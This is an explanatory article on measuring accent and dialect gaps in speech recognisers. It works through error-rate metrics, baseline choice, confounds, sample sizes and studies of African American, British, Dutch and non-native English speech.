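Some products also put a voice activity detector (VAD), a small model that decides whether a stretch of audio contains speech, in front of the recogniser. If the VAD drops speech that it mistakes for silence or noise, the recogniser can't recover it. Mansoor and colleagues ran Whisper on whispered dictations and found a word error rate of 51.4% with a VAD and 10.1% without one, because the VAD removed much of the speech before it reached Whisper. In their own installation of Qwen3-ASR, 32% of the whispered words went missing, and relaxing the speech detection reduced this to 6%. A whisper is faint and lacks the regular vibration of a normal voice, so a VAD can easily mistake it for background noise.

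## How an accent gap is measured against a standard accent

An accent gap is the difference in error rate between a group of speakers and a baseline group. An experimenter can add noise to a recording without changing the words or the voice, but few people speak naturally in two accents. Measuring an accent gap therefore means comparing different people, who usually differ in more than accent. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, note that some studies find higher error rates for women and others for men, and that most, but not all, find higher error rates for non-native speakers. They suspect that these disagreements come more from the studies' methods than from differences between recognisers, since recognisers tend to have trouble with the same groups.

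### One gap, several numbers

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) found average word error rates of 35% for Black American speakers and 19% for white ones. The gap can be reported as a difference of 35 − 19 = 16 percentage points, or sixteen more errors in every hundred words. It can also be reported as a ratio of 35/19 = 1.84, which shows how unevenly the errors fall. The same ratio can be expressed as an error rate 84% higher for Black speakers or 46% lower for white speakers.

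The difference and the ratio between two groups' error rates can move in opposite directions. Suppose a new recogniser cuts the word error rate from 19% to 6% for white speakers and from 35% to 14% for the other group. The difference halves from 16 to 8 points, but the ratio rises from 1.84 to 2.33 because the rate for white speakers fell by a larger proportion (68% against 60%), even though it fell by fewer points (13 against 21).

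For *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected Fair-Speech, a set of about 26,500 voice commands from 593 people in the United States, and used it to test two recognisers developed at Meta. The first was trained on 29,800 hours of transcribed video, and the second on over 2 million hours of data, mostly without human transcripts. The highest error rate for any income group was 10.13% with the first recogniser and 4.95% with the second, and the lowest was 6.99% with the first and 3.07% with the second. The difference between the highest and lowest rates therefore shrank from 3.14 to 1.88 points, while their ratio grew from 1.45 to 1.61. The group with the highest error rate also changed, from people on middle incomes to people on low incomes.

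The difference between two accents' word error rates and the ratio between them are useful for different purposes. The difference matters more to someone who has to fix a transcript. The ratio shows more clearly when progress has favoured one group, but it exaggerates the gap when error rates are low. For example, error rates of 0.4% and 0.2% give a ratio of 2 but differ by only two words in a thousand.

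Many studies compare each group with the whole dataset instead of with another group. If $E_g$ is the group's error rate and $E_{\text{all}}$ the average over everyone, the relative error is

$$100 \times \frac{E_g - E_{\text{all}}}{E_{\text{all}}}.$$

This number depends on who is in the dataset. The table applies it to error rates of 35% and 19% in two imaginary datasets.

| Share of speakers from the 35% group | Average error rate | Relative error, 35% group | Relative error, 19% group | Spread |
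|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27.0% | +29.6% | −29.6% | 59.3 points |
| 10% | 20.6% | +69.9% | −7.8% | 77.7 points |

The recogniser makes the same errors in both rows. Relative errors from datasets with different mixes of speakers are therefore not comparable.

When there are many groups, researchers often report the spread between the best and worst error rates. An average can hide this spread, as Aksënova and colleagues show with two imaginary systems, each serving three groups that make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the population. The first system has error rates of 6.5%, 13.9% and 19.3% for these groups, and the second has 8.9%, 11.4% and 12.4%. Both average 10%, but the spreads are 12.8 and 3.5 points. Aksënova and colleagues weight each group by its share of the expected users because test sets often contain too few speakers from smaller groups.

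A recogniser can have a lower average error rate than another but a wider spread between accents. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) compares recognisers across 26 accent groups. A large model had an average error rate of 27.1% and a spread of 37.6 percentage points, while a medium-sized model given fairness training had an average of 29% and a spread of 29 points. The spread depends only on the groups with the highest and lowest error rates, and it tends to widen as researchers add small groups, since one of them is likely to score very high or very low by chance. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, list alternatives that use every group, such as the standard deviation of the group error rates. They also warn that a narrow gap is not a good result if the recogniser performs poorly for everyone.

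The simplest safeguard is to publish the error rates themselves. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) does this for a method of reducing disparities, tested on EdAcc, a collection of accented English. The error rate fell from 16.1% to 14.9% for the best-served accent group and from 28.7% to 23.5% for the worst-served. The difference between the groups fell from 12.6 to 8.6 percentage points, and the ratio from 1.78 to 1.58. Because the rates are published, a reader can check that the best-served group improved too.

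### Choosing the baseline

The baseline might be the accent with the most prestige, the largest share of the training data, or the lowest error rate. Sometimes the choice between prestige and accuracy makes no difference. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* uses General American, the prestige accent, as the reference for models that answer spoken questions. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 was also most accurate in that accent, answering 93.8% of questions correctly, and least accurate in Mandarin-accented English, at 88.1%, among the four accents tested.

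In Fair-Speech, Whisper large-v2 had an error rate of 6.11% for native English speakers, the more prestigious group, and 3.78% for non-native speakers. With native speakers as the baseline, non-native speakers have a gap of −2.33 points, which looks like an advantage. If the baseline is instead the group with the lowest error rate, native speakers are at a disadvantage of 2.33 points.

The choice of reference group can also change the size of a gap. Among ethnic groups, Meta's recogniser with the extra training data had its highest error rate, 5.09%, for Hispanic speakers. That is 1.06 percentage points above the rate for white speakers, but 1.58 points above the lowest rate, for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. That group had only 22 speakers, so its position may be due to chance.

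A prestige baseline stays the same from one system to the next, and it suits the social question of whether people with lower-status accents get worse service. But it treats one accent as normal and the rest as departures. Lin and colleagues trace this habit to "standard language ideology", the belief that a dominant variety such as General American is the correct one. A baseline chosen by share of the training data suits questions about causes, but developers rarely publish how many hours of each accent they used. Using the group with the lowest error rate as the baseline requires no judgement about status and shows what the system can achieve. However, every other group then has a gap by definition, and the baseline may change with each new model.

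Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, show how much depends on the grouping. Their benchmark, from the voice company Hume AI, includes clips of 23 English accents, which they divided in three ways:

- standard American against all other accents
- native against non-native speakers
- the "three circles" of the linguist Braj Kachru, which separate countries where English is the main native language, countries such as India and Nigeria where it is an established second language, and countries where people learn it as a foreign language

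Among selected systems, the gap between native and non-native speakers ranged from 2.15 points for ElevenLabs Scribe to 8.04 for AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro. Comparing standard American with "all other accents" gave a smaller gap, because the second group includes both non-native speakers and native speakers whom recognisers transcribe well.

Suppose a recogniser has an error rate of 5% on every native accent and 10% on every non-native one, a gap of 5 points. If the clips in accents other than standard American are split evenly between native and non-native speakers, their average error rate is 7.5%, only 2.5 points above standard American. The baseline is 5% in both comparisons, and the second gap is smaller because its comparison group includes native speakers.

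Grouping accents by Kachru's circles shows a pattern hidden by the native/non-native division, which is that many systems did worst on second-language varieties, such as Indian and Nigerian English. The ten best systems had error rates of 6.58% to 12.96% on these varieties, compared with 4.38% to 6.96% on native English.

These figures come from a small accent test of 230 clips, ten per accent, lasting about an hour in total. Each accent has around two and a half minutes of speech, or perhaps 400 to 600 words, so four to six errors would change its error rate by a percentage point. Google's Gemini assigned the accent labels, and at least three people then reviewed them. Comparisons between large groups of accents are more reliable than results for any one accent, but Ayllon and colleagues leave larger samples and paired statistical tests to future work.

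### Other differences between the groups

Differences in recording quality can look like an accent effect. Lin and colleagues report that recordings of marginalised groups more often come from echoing rooms or cheap equipment, and that telephone codecs degrade women's speech more than men's. Recording everyone under the same conditions isolates the effect of their speech, but may understate the trouble some of them have with a product. In Fair-Speech, low-income speakers were more likely to have background noise or poor recordings, and the same may be true in their daily use.

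Age, gender and health can distort the comparison too. Parkinson's disease, for example, makes speech harder to recognise. Herron and colleagues imagine a dataset in which 5% of men but only 1% of women have the disease. If the error rate is 40% for speakers with the disease and 10% for everyone else, men average 11.5% and women 10.3%, although gender itself has no effect. Researchers can prevent this by matching the groups on such traits, if the dataset includes them.

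The text matters as well, since one group may have talked about harder subjects. A common check is perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts the words in the reference transcript. For words $x_1,\dots,x_N$ it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

If the model gives every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50, equivalent to a random pick from 50 equally likely words each time. Similar perplexities suggest that the texts are about equally predictable. But perplexity also depends on the model's biases, so it is not a neutral measure of difficulty. Koenecke and colleagues report that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has a perplexity of 67 for "he's a pastor" and 305 for "he a pastor", which is grammatical in African American English.

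A more direct control is to compare phrases that speakers from both groups happened to say word for word. Koenecke and colleagues matched phrases of five to eight words from Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age. Because the words are identical, any remaining gap must come from pronunciation, rhythm or the recording. But this method leaves out most of what makes a dialect, because a sentence such as "he a pastor" rarely has an exact match in the other group. It therefore cannot be used to measure how much dialect grammar adds to the gap.

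Dialect density measures how much dialect a speaker uses on a scale, in place of a group label. A linguist counts the dialect's pronunciation and grammar features in a passage and divides by the number of words. Five features in thirteen words give a density of 5/13, or 0.38. Researchers can then test whether errors rise with density among speakers of the same group, which a comparison between groups can't show. The measure requires a trained listener, and it counts every feature equally, whether or not the feature causes recognition errors.

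### When the reference transcript "corrects" the speaker

These comparisons all rely on a reference transcript, which may not match the recording when the speech is in dialect. If someone says "he a pastor" and the transcriber writes "he's a pastor", a recogniser that outputs the spoken words is marked wrong, while one that makes the same grammatical change gets a perfect score. Transcripts that standardise grammar can therefore widen the measured gap for a recogniser that transcribes accurately and hide the mistakes of one that doesn't.

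Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024), in *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, compared four human transcripts of the same ten hours of African American English. Linguists who knew the variety produced one, and professional transcribers produced the other three. Scoring one human transcript against another, as if it were a recogniser's output, gave word error rates of about 10% to 20%. A recogniser's error rate could go up or down by 5% depending on which transcript served as the reference.

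Much of the disagreement concerned fillers, repetitions and false starts, which normalisation can partly remove. The next largest category tested was grammatical differences between African American and standard American English, which a normaliser does not usually remove. The transcription company Rev told its workers in its style guide to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". For a speaker of African American English, these instructions can conflict. Rev's recogniser also agreed most closely with Rev's human transcribers, probably because it was trained on transcripts by the same workforce. An evaluation that uses such transcripts as its reference partly measures whether a recogniser follows the transcribers' house style.

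### Averaging by speaker first

Some speakers record far more than others. Imagine a group of four people in which one person recorded 70 clips with an error rate of 40%, and the other three recorded 10 clips each with an error rate of 10%. Averaging over the clips gives

$$\frac{70 \times 40\% + 30 \times 10\%}{100} = 31\%,$$

while averaging each speaker's clips first and then the four speakers gives

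$$\frac{40\% + 10\% + 10\% + 10\%}{4} = 17.5\%.$$

If every member of a second group has an error rate of 17.5%, the first method gives a gap of 13.5 points between the groups and the second method gives none. Herron and colleagues recommend averaging by speaker, since the question is about a group of people rather than a set of recordings. Dividing total errors by total words, as *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* does, gives even more weight to whoever talks most.

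Clips from the same speaker are not independent. A thousand recordings of two speakers still sample only two people with that accent, so a statistical test that treats each clip as a separate observation will make the result look much more certain than it is. Researchers can avoid this by resampling whole speakers instead of clips, or by fitting a model that gives each speaker their own error level.

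Veliche and colleagues fitted such a model, and it changed one of their results. Meta's recogniser with the extra training data had almost equal unadjusted error rates for native and non-native speakers, at 4.66% and 4.71%. Once the model allowed for differences between individuals, the non-native rate was 18% lower than the native rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 29%.

### The Fair-Speech results, re-examined

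Herron and colleagues tested Whisper-medium and two models from the wav2vec 2.0 family on Fair-Speech to see how much the method matters. They removed recordings with a signal-to-noise ratio below 10 dB and speakers with extreme error rates, then compared groups on one trait at a time. The results matched the original ones, including their oddities. People aged 31 to 45 had higher error rates than every other age group, though voices change little in middle age. Men had about twice the error rate of women, a much larger gap than in other studies. Native English speakers did slightly worse than average, while several groups of non-native speakers did better.

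They then compared only groups that were alike in every recorded trait except one, such as men and women of the same age band, ethnicity, income and first language. The overall effects of age and gender disappeared. Ethnicity was the only trait with a statistically significant effect, with error rates higher for Black speakers and lower for white speakers. The men in the dataset were far more likely than the women to be Black, which probably explains much of the original gender gap.

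Herron and colleagues explained the strange result for native speakers when they divided those speakers by ethnicity. Black native speakers had higher error rates than any other group on all three recognisers. Among the remaining groups, there was no consistent difference between native and non-native speakers, so the comparison by first language had picked up a gap between Black speakers and everyone else.

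This is good evidence that comparing one trait at a time can mislead, but weaker evidence that gender, age and income do not matter. Herron and colleagues think they can "reasonably rule out" broad effects of these traits, though many of the narrow groups were small, and women did much worse than men in some of them. Removing extreme speakers is also debatable, because someone with an error rate above 100% may have had a faulty microphone or may be the kind of person the recogniser fails. A fair report would give the results with and without such speakers.

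Figures adjusted for other traits help an engineer find which feature of speech causes errors. Unadjusted figures show which users of a product get bad transcripts, whatever the reason, as long as the dataset resembles those users.

### How many speakers a comparison needs

Because people within a group vary, a gap between two small groups may be chance. Herron and colleagues give the number of speakers that each group needs as

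$$n > \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the gap and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of error rates between speakers. The value of $z_\alpha$ sets the risk of a false alarm, and $z_\beta$ sets the power, the chance of detecting a gap that exists. With a gap of 0.10 (10 percentage points), a deviation of 0.15, a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, they arrive at about 35 speakers per group:

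$$\frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.15^2}{0.10^2} \approx 35.$$

The value 1.96 is for a two-sided test, which can detect a gap in either direction. Herron and colleagues name a one-sided test, for which $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 and the answer is about 28. The larger answer from the two-sided test is safer because the direction of a gap isn't always predictable, as the native speakers in Fair-Speech show.

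Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of speakers needed. Detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 141 speakers per group. Detecting a gap of 2.15 points, like the one for ElevenLabs Scribe, would take more than 750 with the same standard deviation between speakers, although speakers probably vary less on such an accurate system. More recordings of each person help only a little, because they make each person's average more reliable but do not reduce the differences between people.

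Dividing speakers by more traits makes the shortage worse, because each group gets smaller. Fair-Speech has only 17 Middle Eastern or North African speakers and 22 Native Hawaiians or other Pacific Islanders, too few even before dividing them by age or gender. In the narrowest comparison by Herron and colleagues, Whisper did worst on a group of Native Hawaiians, although Native Hawaiians as a whole had much lower error rates than Black speakers. Herron and colleagues treat such extremes with caution, because a very large gap can be statistically significant with fewer speakers, and a few unusual voices can produce a gap that large.

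Testing many pairs of groups adds false alarms. Seven ethnic groups make 21 pairs, so at the usual 5% threshold about one pair would appear to differ even if the recogniser worked equally well for all seven. Lin and colleagues point to the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which tightens the threshold to limit the expected share of false alarms among reported gaps.

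## How large the gaps for accent and dialect are, and where they come from

In the best-known measurement of such a gap, published in 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched 2,141 snippets from each group by length and by the speaker's age and gender, for a total of 19.8 hours of audio. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The rates were 27% and 15% for Microsoft's recogniser, the most accurate, and 45% and 23% for Apple's, the least accurate.

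If a WER above 50% makes a transcript unusable, 23% of the snippets from Black speakers had unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of those from white speakers. Average WER was highest for Black men, at 41%, followed by 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women.

### What lay behind the 2020 gap

The interviews with Black speakers came from three places, with median error rates of 38% in rural Princeville, North Carolina, 31% in Washington, DC, and 20% in Rochester, New York. Rochester's median was close to those of the two Californian sites where the white speakers lived, 18% and 15%. Dialect density, the number of features of African American English per word, followed the same order, at 0.19 in Princeville, 0.088 in Washington and 0.047 in Rochester. The errors therefore seem to depend on how people spoke, which predicts them better than race alone.

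The Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette in 2004 and the others digitally, so tape quality could account for some of the extra errors in Princeville. Koenecke and colleagues think such differences in recording are unlikely to affect their main results, but they acknowledge that all the Black speakers lived in the East and all the white speakers in California, so some of the gap may be regional.

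Missing vocabulary could not explain the gap between Black and white speakers. About 98.7% of the words that Black speakers used appeared somewhere in Google's output, as did 98.6% of those that white speakers used. The Black speakers' transcripts were also slightly easier for public language models to predict. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 45 on them and 55 on the white speakers' transcripts, probably because the Black speakers used fewer different words.

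The last test used 206 phrases that speakers from both groups had said word for word, such as "and then a lot of the". Averaged over the five recognisers, the WER was 19.4% for Black speakers and 9.6% for white speakers. Koenecke and colleagues call this gap as large as the original one. That is true of the ratio of the two error rates (2.0 against 1.8), but the difference in percentage points is smaller (9.8 against 16).

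They concluded that the problem lay mainly in the acoustic models, which match sound to words, and that the likely cause was too little training audio from Black speakers. But matched phrases contain almost no dialect grammar, so comparing them cannot rule out that grammar also contributes.

### Whether the gap persists

Newer recognisers still make more errors on Black Americans' speech. Herron and colleagues' 2026 reanalysis of Fair-Speech found this with Whisper-medium and two wav2vec 2.0 models, even after matching speakers on every other recorded trait. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) tested five open models on 10,036 short utterances by 223 African American speakers. Error rates ranged from 28.5% for the smallest English-only Whisper to 56.4% for an older type of system. The study used small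 or old models and had no white comparison group, so its figures show that such models still make many errors on this speech but do not measure a gap. Neither study gives a figure for current commercial systems to compare with the 35% and 19%.

Other accents have a longer record. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of accented English. In one set, every speaker reads the same paragraph, which begins "Please call Stella". For each set, the paper compared a standard accent, either mainstream US or southern British, with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese-accented English.

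The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those two, which covers accents of the British Isles, it widened again with each of the last few releases. With 16 recognisers, a rank correlation must reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the test could miss a modest improvement. Choosing the worst accent in each set also makes the gaps look larger than those a typical speaker would experience.

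Metzger and colleagues also looked at cases where a newer recogniser did worse than an older one. In two of the eight sets, English with a Nkore accent (Nkore is a language of Uganda) was affected most. When a newer system did worse, its WER on this accent rose by an average of 11.8 points in one set and 14.1 in the other, compared with 2.3 and 2.7 points for mainstream US English. The largest single rise, 65 points, came with MMS, a Meta model built to cover more than a thousand languages.

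MMS was not meant to replace the Whisper model that preceded it in the comparison, so a rise like this is not a step backwards for any one product. But it does show that a developer can release a model without noticing such a failure. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports used test data chosen to represent several accents. The African result is consistent with the Hume AI benchmark, where many recognisers did worst on second-language varieties such as Nigerian and Indian English.

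### British accents in a bank's voice assistant

Gaps between British accents were much smaller in CavaBench, the bank's test set that supplied the Tesco question. Haq and colleagues recorded 90 people in a quiet place. Each person spoke at least 20 of the 200 questions and described their accent in their own words. The researchers sorted the 76 different descriptions into four groups: Scottish, Southern English, Other British (including Welsh, Northern Irish, Yorkshire and Mancunian) and Non-British.

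They then made altered versions of the recordings and tested eleven recogniser set-ups under six conditions. The average error rates were:

| Condition | What it contains | Average WER |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The original recording | 6.0% |
| Reverberation | Simulated rooms with an $RT_{60}$ of 0.3 to 0.8 seconds | 9.8% |
| Noise | Noise, music or babble at 20 to −5 dB | 11.8% |
| Telephony | Narrow telephone bandwidth and codecs | 12.9% |
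| Overlap | Competing speakers at 20 to 5 dB | 20.0% |
| Environment | Several device, codec and loudness effects combined | 28.6% |

The results by accent are averages over all six conditions, so they are well above the clean figure. The table shows eight of the eleven set-ups. "Tuned" means the bank trained the model further on British-accented financial questions.

| Set-up | Southern English | Scottish | Other British | Non-British |
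|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR, whole recording | 11.8% | 11.4% | 11.1% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-ASR, one-second chunks | 12.9% | 22.2% | 13.3% | 12.8% |
| Cohere | 15.8% | 14.8% | 16.1% | 14.5% |
| Whisper Turbo | 18.2% | 16.1% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| Nemotron | 17.4% | 17.4% | 19.7% | 18.1% |
| Nemotron, tuned | 15.8% | 15.2% | 16.7% | 16.6% |
| Parakeet | 16.7% | 15.5% | 18.2% | 16.2% |
| Parakeet, tuned | 16.7% | 15.4% | 17.1% | 16.6% |

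Southern English, the group closest to the prestige accent, had the lowest error rate outright in only one of the eleven set-ups. It had the highest error rate with Whisper Turbo and with Qwen3-ASR on whole recordings. "Other British" had the highest in eight of the eleven. Haq and colleagues suggest that this group is difficult because its accents vary, but an average over them cannot show which accents caused the errors.

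Recording conditions mattered far more than accent in this test. The best and worst groups differed by only 1.5 to 3.3 points, except with Qwen3-ASR in one-second chunks, while going from clean recordings to the hardest condition added 22.6 points. The groups are small, with 20 to 26 speakers each. Even if speakers' error rates had a standard deviation of only 5 points, comparing groups of 23 would reliably detect only gaps of about 4 points or more.

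The questions were scripted, so everyone used much the same standard grammar. CavaBench therefore mostly measures accent rather than dialect. A customer who phrased a question in Scots could have more trouble than the table suggests.

With so few speakers, one unusual person can also shift a group's average. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) looked at individual British speakers instead. It attributes a high error rate for a man from Bradford to his regional accent, but high rates for two other Anglo English speakers mainly to a combination of features of their speech. Another speaker said "um" and similar sounds the most, but the number of errors in his transcript was about average.

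### Gaps that human listeners share

Results for regional accents in Dutch are similar. Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026), in *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, tested nine company systems and three of their own on speech from the Netherlands and Flanders. Most of the systems showed larger gaps for non-native speakers and for severe speech impairment than for region, age or gender. Updates to company systems did not always narrow the gaps.

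The adult non-native speakers in this test were mostly beginners, and none was above lower-intermediate level. Beginners hesitate and make grammatical mistakes as well as having an accent, so the gap does not measure accent alone. The figures for speech impairment come from one man.

A high error rate could also mean that the speech is hard for anyone who isn't used to it. *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) compared recognisers with native Dutch listeners on speech from children, older adults and Flemish speakers. The recognisers performed about as well as the listeners overall, and in some cases better. Google Telephony was the most accurate.

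Popa's student poster from the same project, *How good are humans at recognizing Flemish speech*, gives more detail on the Flemish part. Listeners heard 40 sentences from four regions of Flanders, each up to twice, and typed what they heard. The recognisers had a lower error rate than the listeners but wrote more unrelated words. The listeners made more spelling mistakes and guessed from context.

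The listeners were Dutch, so Flemish was a neighbouring variety to them. Listeners from Flanders might have done much better. Huisman and colleagues also found that the choice of test recordings affected the comparison, which is a reason not to generalise from 40 sentences.

The same pattern appears in English. *Whisper automatic speech recognition and humans are similarly sensitive to accents* compared Whisper with 75 human transcribers on 300 sentences by 20 speakers, half with a US accent and half with a Spanish one. Both made more errors on the Spanish-accented speech, and the increase was roughly similar for each. Larger Whisper models made fewer errors overall, but the accent gap remained.

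That study also compared predictable sentences ("The farmer milked the cows"), odd ones ("The farmer milked the nose") and ones with an invented word ("The marmer milked the nose"). People recognised the last word better in a sentence than on its own only when the sentence was predictable, whereas Whisper did better with all three kinds. Similar accent gaps can therefore come from different ways of processing speech.

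Human listeners also find unfamiliar speech harder to understand, and they can get used to it. This is relevant to what causes the gap in speech recognition, but it does not help a Spanish-accented caller who has to repeat a request.

### Too little training data

Lack of exposure is also the most common explanation for the gaps in recognisers. Mojarad and Tang provide some direct evidence, citing an estimate that African American English makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in open collections of training text, and that common quality filters remove it more often than mainstream American English. This matters for recognisers that learn which words to expect from such text.

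Mojarad and Tang's results suggest that the range of the training data matters more than the amount. They tested two versions of a recogniser built with Kaldi, a toolkit for systems with separate acoustic and language models. One was trained on 250 hours of speech and the other on 2,500 hours from the same collection. The tenfold increase reduced the WER on African American English by only 1.1 points, from 56.4% to 55.3%. The small Whisper model, trained on 680,000 hours of audio from across the web, had by far the lowest error rate despite having the fewest parameters of the neural models compared.

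Balancing the training data does not guarantee equal accuracy either. Mojarad and Tang cite research on Irish in which a recogniser trained on equal amounts of each dialect was still more accurate on some dialects than others. An accent can be harder to recognise because its speakers merge sounds that others keep apart, and balanced data does not remove that ambiguity.

### Sounds that suggest another word

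Many speakers drop the last consonant of a cluster. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) gives the example of "cold" without its "d", which sounds like "coal". A recogniser that expects the full form may write the wrong word. An earlier study of speakers in the Pacific Northwest found that dropping these consonants was the most frequent source of errors related to African American English, although speakers of many other varieties drop them too.

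Mojarad and Tang tested how much it harms recognition, and did the same for a grammatical feature, the omission of "is" or "are" in sentences such as "They almost alike". The table shows each recogniser's overall error rate and the effect of each feature when it occurred without the other.

| Recogniser | Overall WER | Odds ratio for a full cluster | Effect of a missing "is" or "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
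| Kaldi, 250 hours | 56.4% | 2.14 | +9.7 points |
| Kaldi, 2,500 hours | 55.3% | 2.16 | +13.6 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 47.9% | 1.93 | +11.1 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.1% | 1.56 | +13.0 points |
| Whisper tiny | 28.5% | 1.23 | +11.7 points |

The odds ratio is the odds of getting the word right when the speaker pronounced the whole cluster, divided by the odds when the speaker reduced it. If a recogniser gets half of the reduced words right, a ratio of 2.16 means it gets 68% of the full ones right, and a ratio of 1.23 means it gets 55% right. Whisper was thus much less sensitive to reduced clusters than the other recognisers, perhaps because its decoder can use the rest of the sentence to predict the word.

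Reduced clusters changed the error rate of the whole utterance by at most about 3 points. For four of the five recognisers, this effect disappeared when the analysis counted each utterance only once.

This probably understates the importance of pronunciation. A program decided which clusters were reduced, and it agreed with one human annotator on 64% of words and with the other on 41%. The annotators agreed with each other on only 60%. When many labels are wrong, the "full" and "reduced" groups each contain many words that belong in the other, so the difference between them looks smaller than it is. The missing verbs were much easier to label because the transcripts record them.

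### Unfamiliar grammar

Omitting "is" or "are" had a large effect on all five recognisers. A likely reason is that the recogniser inserts the missing verb. If a speaker says "They almost alike" and it writes "They are almost alike", that is one error in three words, a WER of 33%. Some of the effect may also come from length, since leaving out a verb shortens the reference, which makes each error count for more, and the analysis did not adjust for this. The effect was smaller, at 3 to 9 points, in a separate set of utterances that also contained clusters.

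Arithmetic is only part of the explanation. In that second set, a missing verb also made the recognisers less likely to correctly transcribe the words with clusters elsewhere in the utterance. The unfamiliar grammar therefore seems to make neighbouring words harder to recognise.

When an utterance contained both features, the increase in errors was about the sum of their separate effects. The estimates are imprecise, and the combined effect could be up to eight points smaller than that sum or four points larger.

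This finding is compatible with the 2020 conclusion that grammar was not the main problem, because a feature can greatly impair recognition where it occurs and still be too rare to explain much of the overall gap. Koenecke and colleagues' linguist examined 150 snippets from Black speakers. The snippets averaged 47 words, with 3.5 dialect features of pronunciation but only 0.5 of grammar.

A gap of 16 points amounts to about 7.5 extra errors in 47 words. If each feature of grammar or pronunciation caused one extra error, grammar would account for about one of the 16 points and pronunciation for about seven. The other eight points or so would have to come from errors that spread to nearby words, from rhythm and other features that the linguist did not count, or from differences in recording. This rough calculation is consistent with pronunciation being the larger cause overall and grammar being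 a severe problem in particular sentences.

A more accurate model does not necessarily handle either feature better. Whisper had half the overall error rate of the Kaldi systems, yet a missing verb raised its error rate by about as many points as it raised theirs. In a short question to a voice assistant, that increase can be enough to make the request fail.

### Accent inside the recogniser

A recogniser's encoder can carry information about the speaker's accent along with information about the words. Some developers treat this as a cause of the gap and try to remove it. In a common form of accent-invariant training, a second network tries to name the accent from the encoder's output. The encoder learns to recognise the words while making the accent hard to identify, by minimising

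$$L_{\text{words}} - \lambda L_{\text{accent}},$$

where $L_{\text{words}}$ measures errors in recognising the words, $L_{\text{accent}}$ measures the second network's errors and $\lambda$ sets how much the accent penalty counts. If it works, the same word produces similar vectors whoever says it.

However, accent information can be useful. In the American South, "get" can rhyme with "fit", so the same vowel may indicate different words from southern and northern speakers. A recogniser that has identified the accent can use it to choose between them. Removing the information leaves the ambiguity in place, and a high $\lambda$ may raise the error rate for everybody. Finding that an encoder represents accent is therefore not enough to show that this representation causes the errors.

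### What retraining gains and costs

Training on more speech from the affected speakers is the more direct remedy. When the bank trained Nemotron further on British-accented financial questions, the model's average WER fell from 18.2% to 16.1%. WER fell for all four groups, most for Other British speakers (3.0 points) and least for Non-British speakers (1.5 points), so the difference between the best and worst groups fell from 2.3 to 1.5 points.

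The same training helped Parakeet less. Its average only went from 16.6% to 16.5%, although the difference between groups fell from 2.7 to 1.7 points. Results improved by 1.1 points for Other British speakers, stayed the same for Southern English speakers, and worsened by 0.4 points for Non-British speakers. A decline that small could be chance, but it is the kind to expect when the new training data leaves a group out.

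The training data also matched the bank's subject matter and included telephone-style recordings. Some of the improvement must come from learning words such as shop names and from coping with poor lines, and the experiment cannot separate these gains from those due to learning the accents. Haq and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from the training data, not the recogniser's design, but that conclusion is stronger than this evidence supports.

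Choosing a different recogniser reduced errors more than retraining did. Without extra training, Qwen3-ASR had an average error rate of 11.1% when it processed whole recordings. But this means waiting for the recording to end, and the version that worked in chunks was about 3.5 times slower to respond than Nemotron and needed more than twice the memory. A company that needs quick responses on modest hardware may still prefer the retrained model.

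It is less clear whether methods that aim directly at fairness make recognition worse for other groups. The one tested on EdAcc helped both the best-served and the worst-served accents. The comparison across 26 accents was between a medium-sized model with fairness training and a large one without it, so the effect of the training can't be separated from the effect of model size. A proper test would train the same model with and without the fairness method and publish the error rate for every group.

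### Whether accent and noise compound

People with unfamiliar accents also use phones in cars and kitchens. If noise adds the same number of errors for everyone, the two effects simply add up. If it adds more for some accents, they compound. With $E$ for the error rate, the difference to measure is

$$(E_{\text{accent, noisy}} - E_{\text{accent, clean}}) - (E_{\text{standard, noisy}} - E_{\text{standard, clean}}).$$

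Suppose noise raises the WER for a standard accent from 5% to 15%, and another accent has a WER of 8% without noise. If noise adds the same 10 points to both, the second accent rises to 18% and the gap stays at 3 points. If noise triples both rates, the second accent rises to 24% and the gap grows to 9 points. The ratio between the two rates would then be the same as without noise, but speakers with the second accent would have many more mistakes to correct.

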